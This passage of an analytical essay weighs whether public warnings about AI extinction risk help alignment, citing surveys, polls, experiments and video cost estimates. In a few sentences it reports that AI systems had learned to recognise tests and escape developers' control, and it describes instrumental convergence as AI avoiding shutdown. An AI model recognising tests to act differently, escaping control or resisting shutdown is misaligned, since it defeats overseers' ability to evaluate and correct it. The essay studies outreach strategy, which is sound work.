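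The hazard has therefore shrunk, at least for the general message that AI is powerful. Bostrom's point about public ideas still applies, because repeating a familiar idea can make it a higher priority for someone. Governments are the most worrying audience, because they have far more money than most investors and their national security officials are used to asking who is ahead. OpenAI encouraged them in its reply to Musk's lawsuit by calling it "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI". A defence minister who hears that superintelligence could overpower a country may well decide to build it first.

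Specific warnings may also have become riskier than general ones. A general warning that AI could cause a catastrophe gives a terrorist very little useful information. Saying which kind of model is best at helping with a particular weapon is much closer to what Cohen did with his bag of sugar, and the listener can now ask the model for help. Campaigners can usually make their case without such details, but the people who test models need them.

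### Whether the warnings are advertising

Some critics think talk of extinction is good for business. When the pause letter appeared in March 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues criticised it for fearmongering and hype. A company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is very powerful, and investors may care more about the power than the danger.

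The founding of OpenAI gives this some support. Altman sent his email to a very rich man who already feared AI, so it was a kind of sales pitch, and it worked. Anthropic's delay for the sake of safety also doesn't seem to have deterred investors.

The warnings began before the products, which suggests that they aren't marketing. Yudkowsky was worrying about misaligned AI in 2003, when he had no AI product to sell, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Musk complained about DeepMind in private emails that he can't have expected customers to read. Companies with dangerous products usually play the danger down, as tobacco firms did for decades, and AI companies have good reason to do the same because worried people are less willing to use AI.

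A warning can be sincere and still attract investors, so the founders' motives don't show whether warnings brought in money. The timing of the investment is better evidence. OpenAI was in talks that valued it at nearly $20 billion in October 2022, a month before it released ChatGPT and several months before the risk of extinction became headline news. Investors were paying for what the company had built, and the public warnings of 2023 came too late to have persuaded them.

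## Whether outreach distracts or provokes a backlash

A warning that brings no new company into the race can still do damage by drawing attention, staff or money away from more useful work, or by turning people against the cause. People who call AI risk a distraction mean different things. Outside critics say that talk of AI risk hides the harm AI is already doing, while some people within the field worry about researchers giving up research to campaign. Public debate can also focus on an issue that is easy to picture but has little to do with alignment.

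### Harm that AI is already doing

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Critics who take this view reason that attention is limited, so a committee that spends its afternoon on superintelligence has less time for software that unfairly rejects job applicants. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs another version of the argument, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention from present harms. The paper suggests ChatGPT as a simpler explanation for the investment, but accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract from present harms.

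If the critics are right, the rejected applicants lose out, not alignment researchers. The dispute affects the chance of a technical solution mainly because both camps want some of the same things, such as outside testing and legal liability for AI companies, and would probably get them more easily by working together.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, about either AI as a threat to humanity, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not tone. All participants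 then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effects on how people rated immediate harms were as follows:

| Study (2024) | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | *p*-value, corrected for multiple tests |
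|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February) | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 2 (May) | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 (May) | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 (June) | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 (June) | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 (June) | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 (June) | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects are positive, so reading about extinction, if it had any effect, may have made people slightly more worried about immediate harms. The one negative effect, which is what critics would predict, narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but the third and largest study found no similar effect.

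These experiments measured attitudes immediately after a single exposure, so they can't show the effect of a year of such headlines. Respondents can also rate everything highly, while a finance minister or committee chair has to set priorities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

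Some institutions still acted on other harms from AI in 2023, when extinction was suddenly in the news. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Google searches for most critics and their organisations held steady or rose. After allowing for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

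None of this is strong evidence. Grants take months to decide, so those of August 2023 may have been decided before the headlines, and other events may have affected the searches. The Bletchley summit also partly supports the critics, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers. The organisers said that existing international bodies were better placed to handle the rest. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and recommends assuming that claims of distraction are false unless someone shows otherwise. That seems about right for 2023, though nobody appears to have repeated the analysis for the much greater publicity in 2026.

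### Researchers who leave to campaign

Campaigning and alignment research draw on some of the same people and money. Non-technical staff grew faster than technical staff in McAleese's counts, but that doesn't show that the growth came at the expense of research.

Suppose that ten of his 600 technical staff, all of average ability, leave to campaign. The field loses 1.7% of its effort. In the toy model of effort and time, with three years left, their campaigning makes up for that loss if it delays dangerous systems by a total of 19 days. If the ten were the field's best people and had supplied a tenth of its effective effort, the delay would have to be four months. Even 19 days would not be easy to achieve, since no campaign can clearly take credit for the slowdowns of 2026.

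Alignment research loses nothing when a press officer or a retired teacher joins a protest, because they would never have done research. It also loses little to political donations, since the donors would probably have given to another candidate instead. But Public First's $63 million for the midterms would have paid for a lot of research, and some of that money came from Anthropic, which could have spent its share on research. Still, the field currently lacks experienced people more than money, so it probably loses less when a million dollars goes to advocacy than when one good supervisor leaves for it.

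Campaigning may also turn people against safety research. A movement that wants a pause has a reason to stress that nobody knows how to make AI safe. Its members may see safety research as an excuse for companies to carry on, much as some environmentalists oppose carbon capture because it lets people feel better without giving up fossil fuels. Talented people are less likely to take up a problem that everyone around them calls hopeless. But the environmental movement also helped bring enormous sums into clean energy, so the comparison can support either side.

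### A debate about data centres

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation and that people worry more about harms close to home. The American midterms are consistent with this. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centres or their equipment, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine and an outright ban on construction in Ohio, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

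In an August survey of 1,000 American adults by the same researchers, about 65% opposed building data centres in their own communities. When asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their electricity and water bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, and not all of them will have been thinking of catastrophe. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's effect on the environment had also grown over the previous year.

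Warnings about extinction are unlikely to have caused this backlash, since people were complaining about water and noise. But the debate could still draw attention away from alignment. The new Congress has an electoral reason to act on AI, and it could satisfy many of these voters with rules on water and electricity.

Restricting data centres might help alignment by accident, by making computing power scarcer and slowing AI down. But developers can build elsewhere, and safety researchers need computing power too. Campaigners against AI risk who join the fight over data centres gain allies who care about something else and may stop campaigning once a project is cancelled.

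### How climate change became partisan

In the late 1990s, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told the polling company Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. Scholars disagree about why the parties' views diverged, and their explanations have different implications for AI.

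One explanation is an organised effort to spread doubt. Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman examined 141 books published between 1972 and 2005 that played down environmental problems, and linked more than 92% of them to conservative think tanks. Oil companies funded some of these think tanks. The books are evidence of this effort, but they don't show how many voters changed their minds because of it.

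The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula put more weight on who was giving the warnings. They compared nearly 200 polls from 1986 to 2014 with news coverage over the same period. Republican politicians who denied climate change appeared in the coverage less often than one might expect. Messages from Democrats were common, and Republican voters tended to become more sceptical after hearing more of them. On this account, Al Gore's warnings made many Republicans doubt climate change because he was a Democrat. The order of events doesn't prove this, because something else, such as a dispute over a treaty, could have prompted both the Democrats' messages and the scepticism.

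People may also reject a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay showed people a scientific statement about rising temperatures and a policy for dealing with them. Among Republicans, 55% accepted the statement when the policy relied on the free market, and 22% when it relied on regulation. This was an experiment, so the policy caused the difference, but the sample was small and the effect may not last.

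### Whether AI risk is going the same way

If people doubt a problem because they dislike its proposed solutions, supporters of both parties should worry about AI risk until somebody proposes a remedy. The polls from around September 2026 somewhat fit this prediction. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the Politico survey by how people voted in 2024, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) gives party figures for the AP-NORC poll.

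| Answer | Democrats (or Harris voters) | Republicans (or Trump voters) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (The Blaze) | 17% | 17% | 0 points |
| That, or a significant risk of it (The Blaze) | 43% | 34% | 9 points |
| AI development should pause (The Blaze) | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| AI is developing too quickly (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Against data centres in one's own community (Talking Points Memo) | 76% | 52% | 24 points |

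The partisan gaps are smallest on the danger itself and larger on how fast to develop AI and what to build. China seems to be an important part of the disagreement. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's finding that Trump voters in particular want to keep a lead over other countries. Even the agreement about the danger may not last, since the ABC poll in October found a 16-point gap on extinction, though with different wording.

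Republicans and Democrats differ little on some questions about AI. Similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and CBS News found that views on AI did not closely follow partisanship. Neither party is consistently more trusted on the issue yet. A New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small lead on whom voters trust to handle AI (Rothschild, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, 2026). Two weeks later, a Quinnipiac poll had Democrats ahead by 42% to 29% (Quinnipiac University Poll, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 2026). In the AP-NORC poll the parties were almost level, and 39% of adults trusted neither.

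President Trump is the most obvious source of polarisation. He rejected Senator Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, and before the election he told people who opposed data centres that they must want to live in "squalor". His party hasn't entirely followed him. More than half of Republicans think AI is developing too quickly, and many Republican candidates distanced themselves from unrestricted data centre construction as the vote approached. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, so his opposition may even help the warnings gain support among the rest of the public.

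Merkley and Stecula's account suggests that Republicans may come to treat AI risk as a Democratic cause even without Trump mentioning it again, if the best-known politicians warning about it are Democrats and Sanders, an independent who votes with them.

Oil money went mainly to Republicans, but AI industry money has so far gone to both parties. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports light regulation, has one affiliate for Democrats and another for Republicans. It says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Its largest donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes an advertisement praising a Utah Democrat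 for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

A fund that needs support from both parties has little reason to make AI a partisan issue. It can still punish individual critics. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who lost his bid for Congress in June (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). But the two biggest AI political networks put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, after spending $50.7 million in the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Sledge thinks they pulled back when they saw how much the public disliked AI. The backlash in 2026 was much more against the industry than against the people warning about it.

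Polarisation would matter most for government funding and laws. In 2022 Congress passed large clean-energy subsidies with no Republican votes, and in 2025 it cut many of them back with no Democratic votes. An alignment programme that one party started and the other ended would lose trained staff each time it was cancelled, and there may not be enough time left to rebuild it.

### Nanotechnology and the grey goo

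The usual example of a warning that hurt the warner's own research comes from nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described molecule-sized machines that would build products atom by atom. He also warned that such machines might escape and consume every living thing if they could copy themselves, a scenario known as "grey goo". In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy repeated the warning in *Wired* magazine and proposed giving up the most dangerous research.

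President Clinton had announced a large federal nanotechnology programme three months earlier, and scientists who wanted it to succeed did not welcome talk of grey goo. Richard Smalley, a Nobel prize-winning chemist, said Drexler's book had started his interest in the field. In 2001 he argued that Drexler's machines were impossible because their "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. In a published exchange two years later he told Drexler, "you and people around you have scared our children." That December Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years, but hardly any of it went to machines of Drexler's kind. In 2004 Drexler and a colleague wrote that molecular manufacturing didn't need self-copying machines, but by then few chemists wanted to be associated with it.

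Drexler's research might well have gone unfunded even without the public warning, though fear probably made the split quicker and nastier. The best evidence that the warning killed the research is Smalley's remark about children, which he made in what was supposed to be an argument about chemistry. But he also had a technical objection that many chemists shared. Drexler had calculations and designs but no experiment that led clearly towards a working machine, and funding agencies are wary of such proposals even if they frighten nobody. Materials scientists had meanwhile relabelled much of their existing work as nanotechnology, so they had a reason to keep Drexler's definition out of the programme whatever the public thought. Smalley's attack came after Joy's article but also after the funding had been allocated, so the timing doesn't settle whether the warning was to blame.

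The grey goo warning also did no visible harm to the rest of nanotechnology. The equivalent for AI would be a boom in capabilities research while respectable scientists avoided alignment, and the field looked a little like that before 2023. The academics Hobbhahn spoke to worried that safety work would make them seem unserious. Since then, safety papers have become much more common, and researchers as respected as Hinton and Bengio have joined the warnings about AI, whereas the grey goo warning never had supporters of that standing among chemists.

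### Warning too early

A warning can also lose credibility when the harm it predicts doesn't occur. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Far fewer did, and opponents of environmental rules have quoted him ever since. In a smaller example from AI, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

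In 2023 some people in the field feared that the year's publicity had succeeded too soon. If dangerous AI was still twenty years away, by 2028 the politicians who had talked about extinction would look foolish and would be least willing to listen just as the danger was becoming real. Others replied that AI would keep producing impressive and alarming results, so nobody would think the warnings silly.

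If a decade passes without a catastrophe, people who warned of one lose more credibility the more confident their prediction was. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that they are well informed and their estimate is correct, or that they are alarmists and the true risk is zero. If they gave a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years and none comes, she should still think it 47% likely that they were well informed. If they gave a 90% chance, she should lower this to 9%. A careful forecast therefore does little damage to their credibility, at least with a listener who remembers the number. But most people remember the headline, which probably didn't mention the 90% chance that no catastrophe would happen.

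People who warn of extinction can build a track record only by getting smaller predictions right, because nobody would be left to confirm the main one. For years they had said that AI systems might learn to recognise tests and escape their developers' control, and by the autumn of 2026 systems had done both. The AI companies' own leaders were also asking for a slowdown, which would have seemed very unlikely in 2019.

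These events have removed most of the worry that people would dismiss the whole subject as science fiction. But none of the escapes killed anybody, so someone who wants to dismiss the danger can still say that the companies noticed them and dealt with them. Individual forecasts can also still be wrong, and a campaigner who announces that AI will kill everyone by 2030 takes the same risk Ehrlich did.

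## Whom to reach, with what message, and at what cost

Researchers, officials and the wider public can each do something different about AI risk. They also respond to different messages, and some are much cheaper to reach than others.

### What researchers will read

The texts that convinced people already in AI safety tend to put other researchers off. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) showed introductory texts and talks to 28 researchers drawn from a random selection of authors at the main machine-learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked and agreed with each piece and how informative it was. They preferred technical pieces by other machine-learning researchers, especially a blog series by Jacob Steinhardt. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which people in AI safety admire, were the least popular. Respondents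 disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and they wanted empirical evidence.

But readers can like a text without being persuaded by it. One commenter pointed out that Steinhardt's series discusses AI risk only in part of the last of its four posts, so a reader could enjoy it without changing their mind. Another reader of Gates and Burns thought that gentler introductions might persuade more people but lead them to topics that matter less for preventing extinction. The sample was also small, and researchers may have trusted a text because they respected its author. Showing the same text under different names would test this.

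Many researchers already accept the general case. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Far fewer knew the arguments. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. Only 21% knew the concept at least fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which the paper's own table contradicts.)

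Agreement was also fairly shallow. In the same survey, 43% thought people generally overstated the catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the danger is exaggerated.

Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But people who are already worried read more about the subject, and about a tenth of the sample worked in AI safety. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. About half of the experts also expected advanced AI to develop drives for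 self-preservation and control, so many accepted the idea behind instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

Field tested the effect of reading directly by giving each expert one of four texts at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. The effects of the texts didn't clearly differ, but only 87 people got that far, about 22 per text, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Only about 10% of the experts Field emailed had replied.

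Conversation may work better than reading. Five to six months after Gates's interviews with AI researchers, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This is again self-reported, and Hobbhahn's experience in Tübingen suggests that researchers can change their beliefs without changing what they work on. Gates and Burns recommend giving researchers more technical introductions and lists of problems they can start on immediately. That seems right, because most of this audience already agrees that the risk deserves attention.

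### What persuades officials

Nobody seems to have run a similar test on officials. The British taskforce suggests that a few scientists and executives can change what a government funds, and the disease lobbyists got results by knowing which committee to approach. Neither case required many people to be aware of the problem.

The commentator Anton Leicht wants campaigners to keep relying on private persuasion. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he thinks the field's main strengths are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. The opposing view is that private persuasion favours whoever has the most lobbyists. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that elites and institutions mostly decide issues the public doesn't rank highly, and they expect this to favour the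 technology companies on AI.

Informing ministers and informing the public can work together, since a minister who already understands the problem may need public support before acting. But if the public is angry about something else, the minister may act on that instead.

### Changing minds for an evening

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard where Nate Soares of MIRI presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

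| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One further person had heard nothing at all.)

Newcomers changed their views most, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to reach new people. But people who choose to attend a talk with that title aren't typical. The audience's average before the talk was already about three times that of AI researchers in a 2023 survey, although the Harvard question also asked people to assume that nobody would restrain the companies. The second survey was taken the same evening, and people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the paper's authors.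 That survey also can't show what they believed a month later or whether they acted on it.

Wilson ran a pilot study with 100 Americans, of whom 20 were his friends and family and 80 were paid participants. Each spent about three minutes reading one of four short texts. Afterwards 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 21% said "much more concerned". About 80% became more supportive of federal regulation.

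Wilson's figures are weaker evidence than they look. He asked people how the text had changed their concern instead of measuring it before and after, so participants could easily guess which answer he wanted. He had no comparison group that read something else and no follow-up. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest and an explanation of instrumental convergence scored lowest, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

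Hoes and Gilardi ran much larger experiments, which did have a control group, and found that people's estimates of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe rose only slightly.

### Extinction or jobs

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about harms close to home. They give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience they can relate to an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they inferred these reasons from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence that the reasons apply to AI.

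In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages and asked which would make the person most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, while extinction came last on average. (The abstract says it came last in every demographic group, but it was fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.)

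This method ranks messages but doesn't show which of them, if any, prompt people to act. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The method also tested only three messages per theme, so one badly received message was enough to pull down the whole mental-health theme.

The 2026 polls are consistent with Trippenbach and colleagues on what people care about most. Many more Americans saw a high risk of job losses than of extinction, and few of those who expected extinction ranked AI among their top issues. But a third of Americans saw a high risk of extinction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people mentally block out the message. They seem able to believe it without changing what they do.

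Another problem is what the public would ask for. Leicht worries that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns will drop extinction from its agenda. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that their approach could get no further than shallow measures such as age limits on chatbots, which would not fund alignment research. They hope campaigners can steer it towards safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, which would also apply to catastrophic risks.

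The polls and the midterm elections support both sides. Independent safety standards are popular, but when voters could act, they mostly voted to limit data centres. A campaign that starts with jobs or children would therefore need a specific request for safety research from the beginning, because campaigners can't count on adding one after the public has got what it wanted.

### Movements and their radical wings

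The groups that want to organise the public are still small. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to frontier development, and Stop the AI Race asks companies to pause if their competitors do too. In March 2026, Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, where Soares of MIRI spoke. ControlAI provides a tool for emailing elected representatives. GuardRail Now tries to explain the risk of extinction to people with no technical background, and Humans First builds political coalitions.

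Alex McCoy of Humans First argues for a much broader movement. He told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and political influence unless it allies with other groups, and that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres are the ones that will draw crowds. He says Congress will act on AI regardless, and whoever has organised will shape the law. Public opinion seems to support him. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which voters' views of AI were, on balance, more negative than their views of ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency.

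Angry movements can also attract violent people. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly written about the risk of extinction from AI and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous two years or so. PauseAI condemned the attack. Such an attack endangers people and could discredit everyone who warns about AI, though it could instead make peaceful groups look reasonable by comparison.

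Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested these two possibilities in online experiments with 2,772 people. In the first experiment, participants read about one animal rights group and then about a second, more moderate one. Only the description of the first group varied. That group wanted either better conditions for farm animals or a complete end to using them. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, poured blood on delivery trucks and in some cases advocated violence. The second experiment did the same with climate groups.

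Radical tactics by the first group slightly increased support for the moderate one, by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments. In the climate experiment, people also became a little more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its events. But in the animal rights experiment, support for the radical group fell by about four times as much as support for the moderate group rose.

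A radical aim didn't have the same effect as radical tactics. Radical tactics helped the moderate animal rights group mainly when the first group's aims were moderate (support for the moderate group rose from 4.90 to 5.32). When the first group also had radical aims, that support hardly changed (5.12 to 5.17). The difference between these two results narrowly missed statistical significance. If it is real, a group that broke the law while demanding a worldwide halt to AI would do little to raise support for other groups.

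The experiments also favour moderates more than real life does. Participants read about two clearly separate groups, one straight after the other, and Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a favourable comparison more likely. Outside an experiment, opponents can tell the public that all the activists are the same. This would be easy with a lone attacker who had posted on a peaceful group's chat server.

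### What a dollar of video buys

Video is the form of mass outreach with the best public data. Austin and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a measure called quality-adjusted viewer-minutes:

$$\text{views}\times\text{length}\times\text{share watched}\times Q_a\times Q_f\times Q_m$$

The first three terms give the total minutes people spent watching. *Q*<sub>a</sub> is the quality of the audience, with 1 for an average person and more for someone influential or at a turning point in their career. (Austin and Abramovitch suggest it might reach a billion if the American president were the only viewer.) *Q*<sub>f</sub> is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Rob Miles. *Q*<sub>m</sub> runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the funder wants people to hear. Dividing by the cost, including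 the creators' time, gives a figure per dollar.

In 2025, good AI safety channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Austin and Abramovitch compare this with about 10 minutes per dollar for paying people the world's average wage to watch, and about 8 for advertising videos on YouTube. By the same calculation, Wilson got about two minutes per dollar from the readers he paid.

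These comparisons depend heavily on the weights. Miles's channel cost an estimated $1 million over ten years and produced 31.6 million minutes of viewing, or about 32 minutes per dollar. Austin and Abramovitch gave his audience a weight of 12, which could raise the figure to as much as 380 weighted minutes per dollar. The data were also unreliable. One creator replied that his short clips deserved a score of 389 instead of 18, because the ranking had his viewing time wrong by a factor of ten and had overstated his costs.

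The same creator's more basic criticism, in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, is that the measure counts watching when funders want people to act. A small channel, Siliconversations, devoted a whole video to asking viewers to email their representatives. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5%. A video that a larger channel, Rational Animations, made with ControlAI got about 18 times as many views but, he believes, led to far fewer emails through ControlAI's tool. However, counting emails would undervalue a video that starts somebody on a career change that takes years.

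80,000 Hours published unusually detailed figures for its first two long videos. One told the story of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, and the other covered the "MechaHitler" scandal involving xAI's chatbot Grok.

| | *AI 2027* | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
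| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | about $0.40 |

*New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026) reports that two 80,000 Hours videos had passed 10 million and 3 million views by March 2026. The first video got about 525 minutes of viewing per dollar before any weighting, far more than advertising would buy. But 80,000 Hours has no good data on who watched or whether they did anything differently afterwards. It guesses that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. That range is so wide that the low cost per minute is weak evidence of the video's value.

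### From dollars to one more researcher

The table uses the *AI 2027* figures to estimate the cost of gaining one more alignment researcher through a popular video. Most of the steps are guesses. The last column shows how the estimate changes when one guess varies and the others stay the same.

| Step | Figure used | Basis | People left | Plausible range | Cost per researcher over that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
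| Views | 8.9 million | Reported | 8,900,000 | – | – |
| Different people who watch enough to follow the argument | 20% of views | Assumption | 1,780,000 | 10% to 40% | $600,000 to $150,000 |
| Could become alignment researchers within a few years | 1 in 1,000 | Assumption | 1,780 | 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300 | $900,000 to $90,000 |
| Start training because of the video | 1 in 100 | Assumption | 18 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 40 | $30 million to $120,000 |
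| Become technical researchers who would not have done so otherwise | 3% | Half of BlueDot's estimate for its 2022 course, as only about half of the field does technical work | 0.5 | 1% to 6% | $900,000 to $150,000 |

With the central figures, spending $160,000 produces about half a researcher, or one for roughly $300,000. This estimate depends most on the share of capable viewers who start training because of the video. Across the plausible range for that share, the cost per researcher varies 250-fold. The top of the range, 1 in 40, is the rate at which Siliconversations' viewers sent an email, which takes 17 seconds. Changing career is much harder, so the true share could well be below 1 in 100.

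Miles's channel offers a rough check. A few people told Abramovitch they worked in AI safety at least partly because of its videos. If the channel's $1 million had produced four additional researchers, each would have cost $250,000. But Abramovitch asked only people he knew or could easily reach, so he may have missed others, and some of those he found might have entered the field anyway.

BlueDot's course looks far cheaper, at about £15,000 per additional technical researcher if its own estimate is right. But people still have to hear about the course, and a video can help with that. The $300,000 figure also assumes that no newcomer takes a place from someone equally good, although programmes such as MATS already turn away most of their applicants.

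Talking to researchers directly avoids the cost of reaching everyone else. In the example, the video costs about $90 per capable viewer. An hour of a safety researcher's time costs about $150 at the rate in Anthropic's experiment. To match the video on cost, a one-hour conversation would have to be about twice as likely to make someone start training, before counting the cost of finding the right people. That seems achievable, though it uses the time of experienced people, who are in short supply in the field.

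The calculation counts no benefit from reaching the 1.78 million viewers who will never do research. Some of them can vote, donate or write to their representatives, and no number of conversations with researchers could match the video's advantage in prompting those actions.
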